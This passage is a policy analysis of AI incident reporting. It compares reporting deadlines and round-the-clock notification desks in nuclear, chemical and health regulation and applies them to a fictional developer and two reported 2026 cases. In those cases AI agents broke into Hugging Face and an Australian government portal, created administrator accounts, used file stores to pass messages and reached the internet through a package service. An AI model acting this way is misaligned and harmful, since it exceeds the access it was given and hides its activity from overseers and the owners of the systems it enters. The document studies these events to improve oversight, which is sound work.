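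Two other routes are narrower. A national authority that cannot finish investigating a product because it lacks information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The AI Office would then at least know which model was under suspicion. Companies that build on a model can complain to the AI Office, but only about breaches of the Act, and a model can make a dangerous mistake without any breach.

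The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to imposing a duty to report upstream. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component, and must share any fix it writes. The duty covers only security flaws, so it would not apply to a wrong medical dose, and the Act excludes medical devices and cars. Still, it shows that legislators can write such a rule in a sentence or two.

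American device manufacturers have a weaker duty through their quality systems. Since February 2026, the FDA's rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard. Under it, when a supplier fails to meet a manufacturer's purchasing requirements, the manufacturer must raise the failure with the supplier. This works well for faulty batteries, which can be checked against a specification. But a company that buys access to a general model on standard terms may have no specification for children's doses, so the duty may not cover errors in them.

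### Three hospitals and one model

Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, updates its general model on Monday 3 May 2027. The new version sometimes reads a child's weight in pounds as kilograms. A child who weighs 44 pounds (20 kilograms) then gets a dose for a 44-kilogram patient, more than twice the right amount. Three American manufacturers use the model in products that the FDA regulates as devices, and none knows that the others use it.

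| | Cleveland | Atlanta | Tucson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Antibiotic dosing tool | Sedation planner | Seizure medicine adviser |
| Event | 5 May: a nurse spots the dose in time | 10 May: a child stops breathing and needs a ventilator | 13 May: a child goes into intensive care |
| Latest report to the FDA | 4 June | 23 June | 26 June |
| Cause given | Nurse entered the wrong unit | Software output error | Not enough information |
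| Manufacturer's response | Warning beside the weight box | Upper limit on doses | None |

The dates assume that the Cleveland hospital calls the manufacturer the same day, while the other two hospitals take their full ten working days. By 26 June, the FDA has one malfunction report and two injury reports, filed under different brand names and with different explanations. An analyst who looks up any one of the products will find a single event. Larkfield may have heard nothing, and its model is still giving the same advice in other hospitals.

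SB 53 would not help, because wrong advice from a model to a few patients fits none of its four categories of incident. In Europe, Larkfield could have to report serious harm to a patient's health to the AI Office, but only once it knew or suspected that its model was involved.

Three extra fields on the FDA's form would make the connection visible:

- the upstream provider and the name of its model;
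- the exact version, and the date it last changed;
- whether the error recurs when the manufacturer sends the same question directly to the model.

The first two would let an analyst find all three reports in one search and see that they began just after an update. The third would test whether the fault is in the model or in the manufacturer's own software. If the Atlanta manufacturer ran this test, the result would probably contradict Cleveland's explanation.

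Better fields would still not have protected the child in Tucson, because the second report could arrive as late as 23 June. A duty to tell the upstream provider within two days would work faster. Cleveland's manufacturer would have had to contact Larkfield by Friday 7 May, giving Larkfield the weekend to reproduce the error and restore the old version. But the manufacturer blamed the nurse, so the duty would have to cover any dangerous output, whatever its suspected cause. Larkfield should then have to warn its other customers and the regulator when complaints from different products match.

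Even this system would not cover some hospital software. The FDA's paper notes that some uses of generative AI in health care, such as help with clinical paperwork, may not make a product a medical device. If a note-taking program built on the same model copied the wrong weight into a patient's record, the program's maker might have no duty to report the error to anyone.

### Trade secrets, causation and local fixes

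Manufacturers may object that their choice of model is a trade secret. This is a reasonable concern about a public database, but a regulator can collect this information without publishing it, as NHTSA already does with the product version on its form. Notifying the model's provider is more delicate, because the provider may sell a competing product and would learn about its customer's failures. The notice could be limited to the model version, the input with the patient's details removed, and the output.

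The cause of an incident is hard to establish because a general model's answer depends on the manufacturer's instructions, the data it receives and the person using it. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* summarises a study of 266 FDA reports in which 82% of the events involved problems acquiring the data the AI needed, and 11% involved problems with the device, including its algorithms. If products built on general models follow the same pattern, most notices to upstream providers would concern faults those providers cannot fix.

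A report can name the underlying model without blaming it, and the name is most useful when nobody knows the cause. Babic and colleagues point out that some AI errors show up only across many patients. A tool that gives one healthy patient an 80% chance of disease may still be working properly, but it isn't if it gives 100 patients the same figure and only 30 are ill. The upstream provider may be the only company that can compare results across several products, though it would also need to know how often customers use each one.

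Manufacturers can often fix the problem themselves, and faster than the upstream provider, which has to check that a correction does not break other customers' products. Atlanta's upper limit on doses might protect its patients within a day. But it would not help Tucson, and it would stop the Atlanta product from producing further reports while the model went on making the same mistake.

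## Notification desks staffed day and night in nuclear, chemical and health emergencies

Governments pay staff to answer the telephone day and night for nuclear accidents, chemical spills and disease outbreaks because officials may have to act at once, for example to move people away from a radioactive leak. A regulator looking for a pattern in medical device faults can wait weeks for a report. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, set up its desk after an accident in which the first call reached an answering service.

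### The first call from Three Mile Island

Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps supplying water to a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stopped. A relief valve then stuck open and drained cooling water for 2 hours and 22 minutes, while a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, which reproduces part of a presidential commission's report, describes 100 alarms within minutes. One operator later told the commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

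Managers declared a site emergency shortly before 7 a.m. and began making calls. The state's emergency agency alerted its radiation experts, who called the county. The call to the NRC's regional office reached an answering service, which tried the duty officer and the deputy director at home, but both were on their way to work. According to the NRC's timeline, the attempts lasted from 7:10 until the office opened at 7:45. Regional staff reached the control room at 7:50, and at 8:05 an official at headquarters ordered colleagues to activate the operations centre. By then the plant had declared a general emergency, the highest level.

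The answering service delayed the report by about 35 minutes, but the plant had already taken three hours to declare an emergency. The NRC said afterwards that, as far as it knew, the timing had met its rules. In practice it had accepted any report made within an hour of "determining reportability", a trigger much like the one in New York's AI law. It also said it now believed it needed earlier notice.

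An earlier call with the reactor's manufacturer might have helped. Shortly after 6 a.m., a company representative joined a conference call and asked whether the operators had shut a backup valve. Someone checked, and the operators shut it at 6:22. The commission could not establish whether his question was the reason, but he had asked the right question within minutes, after the crew had misread the same instruments for two hours. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the reactor core was above the water.

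### What the NRC built afterwards

Once the NRC knew about the accident, it had trouble keeping in touch with the plant because callers had overloaded the local telephone exchange. President Carter sent White House technicians to set up a private network linking NRC headquarters, the governor's office and the NRC's trailers at the site (Callan, 1998, *Upgrading the NRC Operations Center Emergency Telecommunications System*). The network stayed in use for nearly a month.

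The NRC then made private lines permanent, and according to its *Task III.A.3* every operating reactor had them by August 1980. Lifting the handset in a control room rang the operations centre in Bethesda, Maryland. According to NRC's *Information Notice No. 82-15* (1982), staff worked there 24 hours a day and recorded the calls, while regional offices diverted their telephones to the centre after hours and each kept a duty officer on call. Plants therefore no longer depended on an answering service.

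By 1990 the lines cost more than $5 million a year in 1998 prices, partly because manufacturers had stopped making the equipment. A redesign brought the cost below $100,000, but changes to a federal telephone contract later raised it to about $800,000.

The emergency a plant needs to report can also disable its phone lines. When a tornado hit the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in June 1998, it knocked out the NRC's lines and the telephones for reaching state and local officials, leaving only the company's microwave link. An AI desk could probably use ordinary telephones, but a developer whose AI agents have taken over part of its network would need a way to call that does not run through that network.

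### One call, step by step

The times allowed for a report depend on severity. eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* gives the rule as it stood in July 2026:

| Latest call to the NRC | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| 1 hour after declaring an emergency | Any of the four emergency classes |
| 1 hour | An authorised departure from the plant's technical limits |
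| 4 hours | A shutdown that those limits require; emergency cooling water entering the reactor; a safety event that the company will announce or report to another agency |
| 8 hours | Serious damage to a safety barrier; a fault that could have disabled a safety function; taking a contaminated person to hospital |

The four emergency classes are, in rising order, unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. Each plant has an agreed list of instrument readings and conditions for each class, and must be able to classify an emergency within 15 minutes of those signs appearing. This leaves much less room than in 1979 to argue about when the company made its determination. Shift managers use the classes to decide whom to call. The better-known International Nuclear Event Scale, on which Three Mile Island rates 5 out of 7, is a separate system that officials use mainly to explain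 events to the public.

Suppose cooling equipment fails at an American reactor at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The shift manager compares the readings with the plant's list of emergency conditions and declares an alert at 3:10. The plant then has 15 minutes to tell state and county officials, who are responsible for protecting the public, and must call the Nuclear Regulatory Commission immediately afterward.

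An NRC headquarters operations officer answers the call and takes the emergency class from the caller. The officer then asks questions that the plant already has on a worksheet, including what happened, whether all systems worked properly, who else the plant has told, and whether anything is unusual or hard to explain. PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual*, an unofficial summary of a 2026 federal notice, gives a total of 563 responses and 281.5 hours a year, or half an hour per response.

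The officer brings in the regional duty officer and senior managers, who decide whether to call in specialists. The emergency response officer, also on shift, contacts other agencies. By 4:10 the plant must be sending live data from its instruments. It must also report at once if its condition worsens, and pass on "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". If the NRC asks, someone at the plant must stay on the line.

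The company still runs the reactor, and the NRC mostly asks questions and gives advice. The NRC can also issue orders that take effect immediately, including an order to shut down. State or local officials decide whether to evacuate. Headquarters staff far from the site can also make serious mistakes. Two days after the Three Mile Island accident, NRC staff mistook a radiation reading taken directly above the plant for one taken outside its boundary, and recommended an evacuation that the reading did not justify.

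The NRC says it needs these reports immediately because it may have to act at once to protect people, or may need accurate information to respond to public concern, as federal officials did during November's computer outages.

### Staffing gaps and an industry petition

The NRC has not always filled both posts. Lochbaum (2017), in *Like Bonnie Tyler, NRC is Holding Out for a HERO*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found that in the summer and autumn of 2017 the second person on shift was often there only to summon help if the operations officer fell ill. The NRC attributed this to staff moves and a temporary hiring freeze, and said it was training replacements. The operations officer was always present, but the shift lacked the person who calls other agencies. The shortage therefore weakened the passing of reports to those agencies, a step the AI laws also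 neglect.

In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the plant owners' trade association, petitioned the NRC to stop requiring immediate reports of non-emergency events, but did not ask for any change to emergency calls. According to *50.72 Proposed Rule* (Sieracki), the commissioners told staff in 2021 to draft changes without shifting the work of gathering and checking the information onto the NRC's inspectors at the plants. *Proposed Rule* (Furstenau, 2024) sought approval to publish a proposal that would drop some of the reporting criteria. The rule still required four- and eight-hour reports in July 2026.

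### One call about a spill

The US Coast Guard runs the National Response Center, which takes reports of oil and chemical spills at any hour. Callers do not have to work out which agency is responsible, because a duty officer sends the details to the federal on-scene coordinator already assigned to that area. The coordinator comes from the Environmental Protection Agency inland and from the Coast Guard on the coast. Other federal agencies and the states receive reports in the categories they have asked for.

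This system is useful because the coordinator can direct the clean-up, hire contractors using a federal fund and recover the money from the polluter later. The center itself does not send anyone or check what callers say.

The center receives roughly 30,000 reports a year, or about 80 a day. Many concern small spills, and several people may report the same one. First estimates of the amount spilled are often wrong, and the center's records may never include the corrected figure. Its database is therefore a poor guide to how much has been spilled, though the calls may have worked well as notifications.

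The National Response Center also cannot help until someone calls. In July 2010 an Enbridge oil pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan. Control room staff in Canada misread the alarms and restarted the pumps twice. The company learned of the leak from a gas utility worker about 17 hours after the rupture, then took more than two hours to call the center. Residents had been calling the local emergency number about the smell since the previous evening, but nobody connected their calls with the pipeline. In 2017 the pipeline regulator required operators to notify the center within one hour of confirmed discovery, and to confirm or correct that first notice within 48 hours.

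### Focal points for outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, a treaty with 196 parties, require each country to designate a national focal point, an office that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at all times. A country should assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours. If an event could become an international emergency, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of completing the assessment.

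To decide, officials work through four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread across borders?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

Two yeses mean that the country must notify. A few diseases, such as smallpox, require notice even for a single case.

Applying this scale takes more judgement than checking a list of instrument readings, and officials do it less consistently. In 2009 researchers sent ten invented events to the focal points, and about three-quarters replied. Typically four out of five focal points agreed with an expert panel on the events the panel thought countries should notify, but only about half agreed with it on the others. The focal points were therefore much better at recognising serious events than at screening out the rest. Reporting too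 much is safer than reporting too little, but it creates more work for whoever receives the reports.

Countries do not always meet the deadlines. WHO picked up reports of an unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan from public sources on 31 December 2019 and asked China about them the next day. The treaty requires a first reply within 24 hours, but China's came on 3 January. A committee that reviewed the regulations during the pandemic found that focal points in many countries lacked the authority to get information from other parts of government. Such a focal point may have little to report even when it is staffed day and night.

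The treaty lets WHO act on unofficial reports and ask the country concerned to verify them, so it did not have to wait for China to notify it. No American state AI law gives the agency that receives incident reports the same power over a developer.

### California's State Warning Center

Cal OES already runs such a desk. Staff at the California State Warning Center answer calls at all hours about earthquakes, fires, spills and other emergencies, and pass the reports to state and local agencies. A business in California that spills a hazardous material must immediately report it to the centre by telephone. The duty also covers threatened releases, so a company may have to call before anything has leaked.

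Cal OES has not published a route for AI incident reports to reach this desk, and its page linking to the AI reporting portal does not mention the State Warning Center. Staff may have an internal arrangement to alert the desk when a serious report arrives, but SB 53 does not require one. An AI company has 15 days to submit a form to Cal OES, while a chemical company with a cracked tank must phone the agency's officer on duty.

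A developer can still call the warning centre. The call might satisfy SB 53's separate duty to warn within 24 hours, since the developer chooses whom to warn.

The California Cybersecurity Integration Center, whose web page links to the portal, would be a good place for the desk to send many of these calls. Its founding statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires it to warn government agencies and private partners of cyberattacks. Cal OES must therefore already give the kind of warning that SB 53 leaves out, at least when an AI agent breaks into a computer. The centre includes representatives of the FBI, the Highway Patrol, the state's health agency and the association that coordinates utilities in emergencies, and it has a cyber incident response team.

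By 1 January 2027 the centre must also produce a playbook for sharing information about AI threats. The playbook must require state contractors and vendors that provide AI services to share known threats and vulnerabilities in what they sell to the state, and it may invite others to do so. But the statute allows officials to pass the threat and defence information they receive under the playbook only to approved state employees and contractors. If an AI company used this channel to warn that its agent was inside a private water utility, officials might need another legal basis for telling the utility.

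### What an AI desk would need

The staff of a similar desk for AI incidents need a script, a specialist on call and a list of duty officers who have agreed to take referrals, but they need not be experts in the danger themselves. The list needs a separate entry for each kind of danger and should include the developers' own duty officers. A reactor's control room always has someone who can shut the reactor down, but an AI company may have nobody on a Sunday with both the knowledge and the authority to stop a model.

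The officer also needs permission to wake people without asking a supervisor first, because an officer who has to ask before calling a deputy director at 3 a.m. will sometimes wait until morning.

Drills are a cheap way to find these faults. American nuclear plants hold a full exercise with state and local authorities every two years, and WHO's Western Pacific office tests whether focal points answer its messages. A single practice message would have shown Services Australia how long a warning could sit in the inbox that OpenAI used. Nuclear plants take such preparation seriously because of a 1980 rule, according to the NRC's *History of Emergency Preparedness*. No new reactor could get an operating licence without a satisfactory emergency plan, and existing plants had until April 1981 to produce one. AI developers need no licence, so a legislature would have to require the drills directly.

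Severity is harder to judge for AI than for a reactor, because no dial shows how dangerous an agent is. A usable scale would have to rest on things that an engineer can see without a lawyer. One possibility, which no government has adopted, looks like this:

| What the developer sees | Call within | Whom the desk contacts |
|---|---|---|
| An agent has broken its limits but reached no outside system | One working day | An analyst, the next morning |
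| An agent has entered someone else's system and the developer has stopped it | 4 hours | Cyber duty officer, who warns the owner |
| An agent is still active in an outside system, or someone has copied the weights | 1 hour | Cyber duty officer and FBI |
| People are in danger, for example because a user seems close to making a weapon | Immediately | The agency for that danger, and a senior official |

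In the Larkfield case, the fictional break-in at a water utility, the engineer who stopped the agent at ten on Monday morning would have had until 2 p.m. to call the desk. The duty officer would have asked for the internet address, and the state's cyber unit could have traced it and called the utility that day or the next, instead of on Friday. The desk would have saved three or four days, but it would not have shortened the 56 hours before anyone at Larkfield read the alert.

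The scale would sometimes mislead callers. Larkfield's engineer would have chosen the second row because she did not know that the agent had left a second account at the utility. That is a good reason to copy the nuclear worksheet's question about whether there is anything the caller cannot explain. Companies would also dispute the first row, as plant owners dispute their non-emergency reports. Legislators could drop that row or accept monthly totals for it without losing any emergency calls.

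A notification desk also doesn't give its government new powers. The NRC's duty officer can reach someone with the authority to order a reactor to shut down, but California's duty officer could not yet reach anyone with the authority to order a developer to stop a model.

### Cost per call and proposals

Keeping two people on duty at all times takes 17,520 hours of work a year, or about ten full-time staff. At an assumed $200,000 each, including overheads, that is $2 million a year. Divided among the NRC's 563 reports, that is 31 staff hours and about $3,500 per report. The NRC's officers also take calls from states, other federal agencies, the public and foreign countries, according to the NRC's *Emergency Notification System*, so the true figures per report are probably lower.

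An AI desk would get fewer calls. If developers reported 200 incidents a year, a separate desk of the same size would cost $10,000 per call. The industry could easily afford this, and New York already makes large developers share the cost of its AI office. Staffing is the bigger problem, because officers who take a serious call only once a month lose practice, and good staff leave jobs with so little to do.

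Adding AI incidents to an existing desk would solve most of the staffing problem. The National Response Center and the State Warning Center are already staffed day and night, and their officers take enough calls to stay in practice. They would need to add a script, some training and a rota of AI specialists on call. An officer who usually handles diesel spills might misjudge an AI report, but would only have to choose a row on the scale and phone the specialist.

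Most published proposals for routing AI incident reports describe something slower than an emergency desk. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggested that the US government appoint a coordinator to receive reports of dangerous model capabilities and pass them to the agencies and companies best placed to defend against them. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to share information about AI security threats with operators of critical infrastructure. Both would help defenders prepare for a new kind of attack, but neither is built around a duty officer who takes calls at any hour and alerts someone immediately.

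Cal OES could put the State Warning Center's telephone number at the top of its AI portal, with an instruction to call first if the incident is still going on. California would not need to wait for a new institution to do this.

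## Reporting deadlines compared with the speed of the incidents

Reporting deadlines for AI incidents range from 24 hours to 15 days. In the two best-documented cases of 2026, though, most of the delay came before a reporting period could have started, because OpenAI did not yet know what its agents had done. A shorter deadline would not have helped Hugging Face, but it would have helped Australia somewhat. Shorter deadlines matter far more when the harm continues after the developer finds out.

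### The deadlines side by side

| Regime | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | Can the recipient act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days | Cal OES | It can pass the report on, but cannot give the developer orders |
| California, imminent danger | Discovering that the incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone | 24 hours | An authority the developer chooses | Yes, if the developer chooses well |
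| New York, from 2027 | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning enough for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | DIGIT, in the financial regulator | It can question the developer and alert other public bodies |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Learning enough for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Emergency agency and attorney general | The agency can contact local responders; the attorney general can sue |
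| EU Code of Practice | Learning, or reasonably suspecting, that the model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office | It can restrict a model on the market, but slowly |
| US cyber incident law (CIRCIA), not yet in force | Reasonably believing that a substantial incident occurred | 72 hours | CISA | It can help victims and warn others |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Learning that an attacker is exploiting a flaw in a product | 24 hours | ENISA and a national cyber response team | Yes, against cyberattacks |
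| US nuclear plants | Declaring an emergency | 1 hour | NRC | Yes, and it can order a shutdown |

Laws with reporting deadlines of a day or less send the report to someone who can, or at least should, respond. The AI laws with longer deadlines mostly send it to an office that would then have to find a responder.

Opinions about what counts as a short deadline have changed quickly. In 2025 a law firm's guide, Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*, called the 72-hour limit in the vetoed SB 1047 "aggressive". New York and Illinois have since adopted the same limit, and California's expert panel wants a 48-hour limit.

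### Adding up the delay

The time from the start of an incident to a public response is the sum of the six steps that a report goes through:

*total delay = detection + decision + notification + triage + onward routing + action*

A deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident limits only the time spent deciding whether it is reportable and notifying the agency. If the deadline starts when the company formally determines that the incident is reportable, it limits only the time spent on notification. Cutting California's deadline from 15 days to 48 hours would therefore speed up a report by at most 13 days, and only if the company would otherwise have taken the full 15.

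The dates of the two cases allow a rough calculation. The decision and the notification share a row because OpenAI has not published separate dates for them.

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Detection by OpenAI | 9 days, 11 to 20 July | Up to 54 days, 19 June to 12 August |
| Decision and notification | Same day to Hugging Face; up to 3 days to the European Commission | At least 29 days, to 10 September |
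| Triage | Not public | 5 days, to 15 September |
| Onward routing | None known | 4 days, to 19 September |
| Action | 3 days for the main shutdown of the models | Up to 5 days, to 24 September |
| Total | 12 days | 97 days |

The Hugging Face column shows OpenAI's own response, since no public body is known to have done anything in those 12 days that affected the outcome. Triage of the Medicare report is counted as ending when Services Australia confirmed the flaw. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the agency told the country's cyber security centre the same day, but the prime minister's office heard four days later.

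### Hugging Face: the developer knew too late

OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, seven days after it ended. Counting from that date, a 48-hour deadline would have fallen 9 days after the attack ended, a 72-hour deadline 10 days after, and a 15-day deadline 22 days after, on 4 August. Even an immediate report would have come a week too late to help Hugging Face stop the attack. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

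A report on 4 August would not have helped contain the models either. OpenAI had shut down nearly all work with that model family by 23 July, and it shut down the last version, which it had overlooked, on 29 July. It had also announced its role on 21 July, a day before a 48-hour report would have been due.

Detection took nine of the 12 days. NPR reports that OpenAI has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The company later checked some of the records from July with an automatic review system, one of the controls on its commercial products, and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI ran this test itself and already knew what had happened, but the result suggests that better monitoring could have saved more time than any deadline.

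Starting the reporting period earlier would also have made more difference than shortening it. OpenAI had two warnings before the attack of 11 to 13 July, and deadlines counted from those warnings would have fallen much earlier.

| If the clock had started on | 48 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June, when an alert pointed to a cybersecurity test | 29 June | 30 June | 12 July |
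| 5 July, when staff found that agents controlled an internal service | 7 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July, when staff found Hugging Face credentials | 22 July | 23 July | 4 August |

Starting the reporting period on 27 June instead of 20 July makes every deadline 23 days earlier, while shortening the period from 15 days to 48 hours makes the deadline 13 days earlier. If the period had started on either of the early dates, a 48-hour or 72-hour report would have arrived before the attack.

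This comparison makes the short deadlines look more useful than they would have been, since no American state law would have made either warning reportable. An early report might also have been out of date within days. OpenAI discovered the agents in its internal service on 5 July, and by 8 July they had found another way to communicate, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which reconstructs the events from a talk OpenAI gave.

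### Medicare: slow to find, then slow to tell

OpenAI discovered the Medicare break-in by 12 August at the latest, so the 54 days to detection may be slightly too high and the 29 days from detection to reporting slightly too low. Detection was still the longest step. But 29 days was a long time to take to send a five-paragraph email, and a deadline would have shortened that delay.

If Australia had required a report within 15 days, the report would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before the email arrived. A 48-hour limit would have made it due another 13 days earlier, on 14 August.

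Earlier notice could only have protected the portal from other intruders. The information the agent took was a smaller concern. Deputy prime minister Richard Marles called it "not particularly sensitive" and said the government had since published it, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

The government's steps took the last 14 days. If OpenAI had reported within 48 hours and a staffed desk had cut those 14 days to two, the two changes together would have saved 39 days. If OpenAI had instead checked its agents' records every week and found the break-in within seven days, that alone would have saved 47 days.

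However, a weekly check might have missed it, because in June, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff did not know what to look for. The comparison still shows where Australia should expect the largest savings. A reporting deadline by itself would not oblige anyone to search.

### Harms that continue

A reporting deadline can reduce harm only if the harm can continue or recur after the company learns of it. The theft of model weights is the clearest example of such harm.

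Suppose someone copies the model weights of Larkfield, the fictional developer, over a weekend, and its staff notice at nine on Monday. The copy is on a rented server, which the cloud company would freeze if the police asked. By Thursday the thief may have moved it abroad, and two weeks later there may be several copies on machines that nobody can trace. CIRCIA would probably require a report by Thursday and the EU's Code by Saturday, while California's deadline would not start until the theft led to someone's death or injury. Larkfield would need to call the police on Monday to give them a good chance of acting while there is only one copy.

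Reporting speed matters less once copies of the stolen model have spread. The thief could misuse the model for years, so 13 days would make little difference to the total harm, though hospitals and utilities would still want to know as soon as possible.

A dangerous capability in a public product does harm at a steadier rate. If a certain phrasing got Larkfield's chatbot to give working instructions for a toxin, and five people a week used it, about eleven people would have the instructions after 15 days, compared with one or two after two days. Larkfield can block the phrasing on its own, but it can't question the people who already have the instructions, and it doesn't know whether the phrasing works on other companies' models. A quick report would leave the police fewer people to find and let other developers test their models sooner.

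OpenAI's announcement of the July break-in probably prompted the search in which Anthropic found its own three break-ins. If OpenAI had kept quiet until 4 August, the victims would probably have waited about two weeks longer for a warning.

### When a company "discovers" an incident

SB 53 does not define "discovering". Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for companies' chief lawyers, lists "discover" among the undefined terms that trigger deadlines and advises companies to define it themselves. This is sensible for a company that wants its staff to follow one rule, but it also lets the company decide when its reporting deadline starts to run.

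A company could decide that it has discovered an incident only when a committee of lawyers says so. It could treat everything before that as an investigation, as OpenAI did for four weeks in the Medicare case. It could also leave alerts with junior staff who have no instructions to pass them on. Not monitoring for incidents would cost the least, and the company would then rarely discover any.

The EU's Code leaves less room for delay because it requires only a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved. The word "aware" alone would allow more delay. European data protection regulators, who apply that word to breaches of personal data, consider a company aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred, and they allow it a short investigation first.

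American health privacy rules define discovery more strictly. A breach counts as discovered on the first day that any employee or agent of the organisation, other than whoever committed it, knows about it or would have known with reasonable diligence. Under this definition, Larkfield's reporting period in the water utility case would have started on Monday, when an engineer read the alert, regardless of what its lawyers concluded on Wednesday. An official could even argue that it started on Saturday, when the software raised the alert and nobody was there to read it.

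California could copy this definition with a short amendment. But reasonable diligence, though easy to judge in hindsight, is hard to judge on a Saturday night with several hundred alerts waiting, so a nervous company might report them all. The SEC's rule for listed companies is a milder alternative. It gives them four business days to report a cyber incident after deciding that it is material, and they must make that decision without unreasonable delay after discovering the incident.

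None of these definitions makes a company look for incidents. Engadget's account suggests that OpenAI's own proposal for SB 53, that developers monitor models during training and evaluation, would do more to make companies look. Combined with a strict definition of discovery, the proposal would shorten the longest step in both cases.

### What short deadlines do to reports

Data breach laws already set short reporting deadlines. The EU's 72-hour rule for breaches of personal data took effect in May 2018, while the United Kingdom was still a member. That September James Dipple-Johnstone, a deputy commissioner at the British data protection regulator, said its breach line was getting about 500 calls a week. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to staff that there was nothing to report. He also complained that reports gave too little detail, and that some callers' lawyers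 had not authorised them to give any.

Listed companies in the United States over-reported in a similar way. Some filed reports under the SEC's heading for material incidents before they had decided whether the incidents were material, and in May 2024 an SEC official asked companies to use a different heading in such cases.

These drawbacks are fairly modest. A caller who learns in ten minutes that no report is necessary has wasted little of anyone's time. A thin report can also be accurate. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that Hugging Face's first notice, which mentioned limited datasets and credentials and left the effect on customers open, had the right level of certainty for that date. The longer account of 27 July contained mistakes. Hugging Face later corrected the length of the attack and the description of the datasets, and on 30 July it corrected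 its account of the part outsiders played.

Waiting doesn't guarantee accuracy either, as OpenAI's email to Australia showed.

The objection that reporting takes staff away from containment is harder to assess, because most of the evidence comes from companies opposing a deadline. When India introduced a six-hour limit for cyber incidents in 2022, international business groups asked for 72 hours instead. But the objection is plausible. It would have been wrong to take OpenAI's responders off containment to fill in a form in the first hours of 20 July, when they disabled 311 file stores that agents were using to exchange messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

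Someone other than the engineers handling the incident could have called the government. OpenAI had outside lawyers and a company-wide response under way, and a frontier developer can afford a duty officer whose only job is to talk to governments. The objection that reporting distracts responders is stronger for victims, because a small company fighting an intruder may have only two people who understand its systems. This is a good reason to give developers shorter deadlines than victims.

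### A call first, a report later

The usual compromise is an immediate call with the basic facts, followed by a written report once the company knows more. The rules for American nuclear plants and the EU's cyber laws both follow this pattern. For an AI incident, the caller would need to say whether an agent has entered someone else's system, whether it is still there, and whom to call back.

The EU's Code also has reporting stages, although it allows days for the first report. According to act legal, companies may group similar incidents if they meet the deadline for the earliest, which should mean fewer near-identical reports. It also notes that the Commission's template has no clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, so an official could mistake a first guess for the company's conclusion.

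Such mistakes are the main risk of a quick first message, since readers tend to keep their first impression. Services Australia spent days treating OpenAI's email as a tip about a security flaw. OpenAI had offered a briefing in that email, according to Information Age, but KBIA reports that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September, 12 days later. A rule could require the developer to brief the agency within a day of the first notice.

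Companies also fear that a hurried report will become evidence against them. Australia may partly address this fear, since companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics. That would reward early, incomplete reports over late, polished ones. The protection cannot work until the government decides how many hours or days count as prompt.

OpenAI's framework for publicly disclosing incidents puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track", Tom's Hardware reports, apparently for security reasons. Delay is reasonable for a public notice, which could reveal an unfixed flaw to attackers, but the owner of the affected system needs a private warning long before publication.

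### Automatic alerts

Software could speed up notification further by alerting a public agency without waiting for anyone at the company to decide, much as Hugging Face's systems now page its own staff. A law could require developers to copy their most serious alerts to a desk outside the company, so that someone else also reads them.

An agency reading the same alerts would usually understand them less well than the company, however. The alert of 19 July concerned unusual requests to an identity service, and even OpenAI's responders did not connect it with Hugging Face at first. An agency receiving hundreds of such alerts from several companies would need engineers who knew each company's systems. Companies could also make their monitors less sensitive to send fewer alerts, which would make their own detection worse. And an alert does not stop an incident by itself, as the escape of 20 September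 showed if California's account is right.

A narrower version would send an alert only for something that should be impossible, such as a test machine connecting directly to the internet. It would produce few false alarms, but it would probably have missed the start of the July incident. In May the agents reached the internet indirectly, through Artifactory, the service that stored software packages for OpenAI's tests. They misused it to fetch outside files, and fetching files was its normal function.
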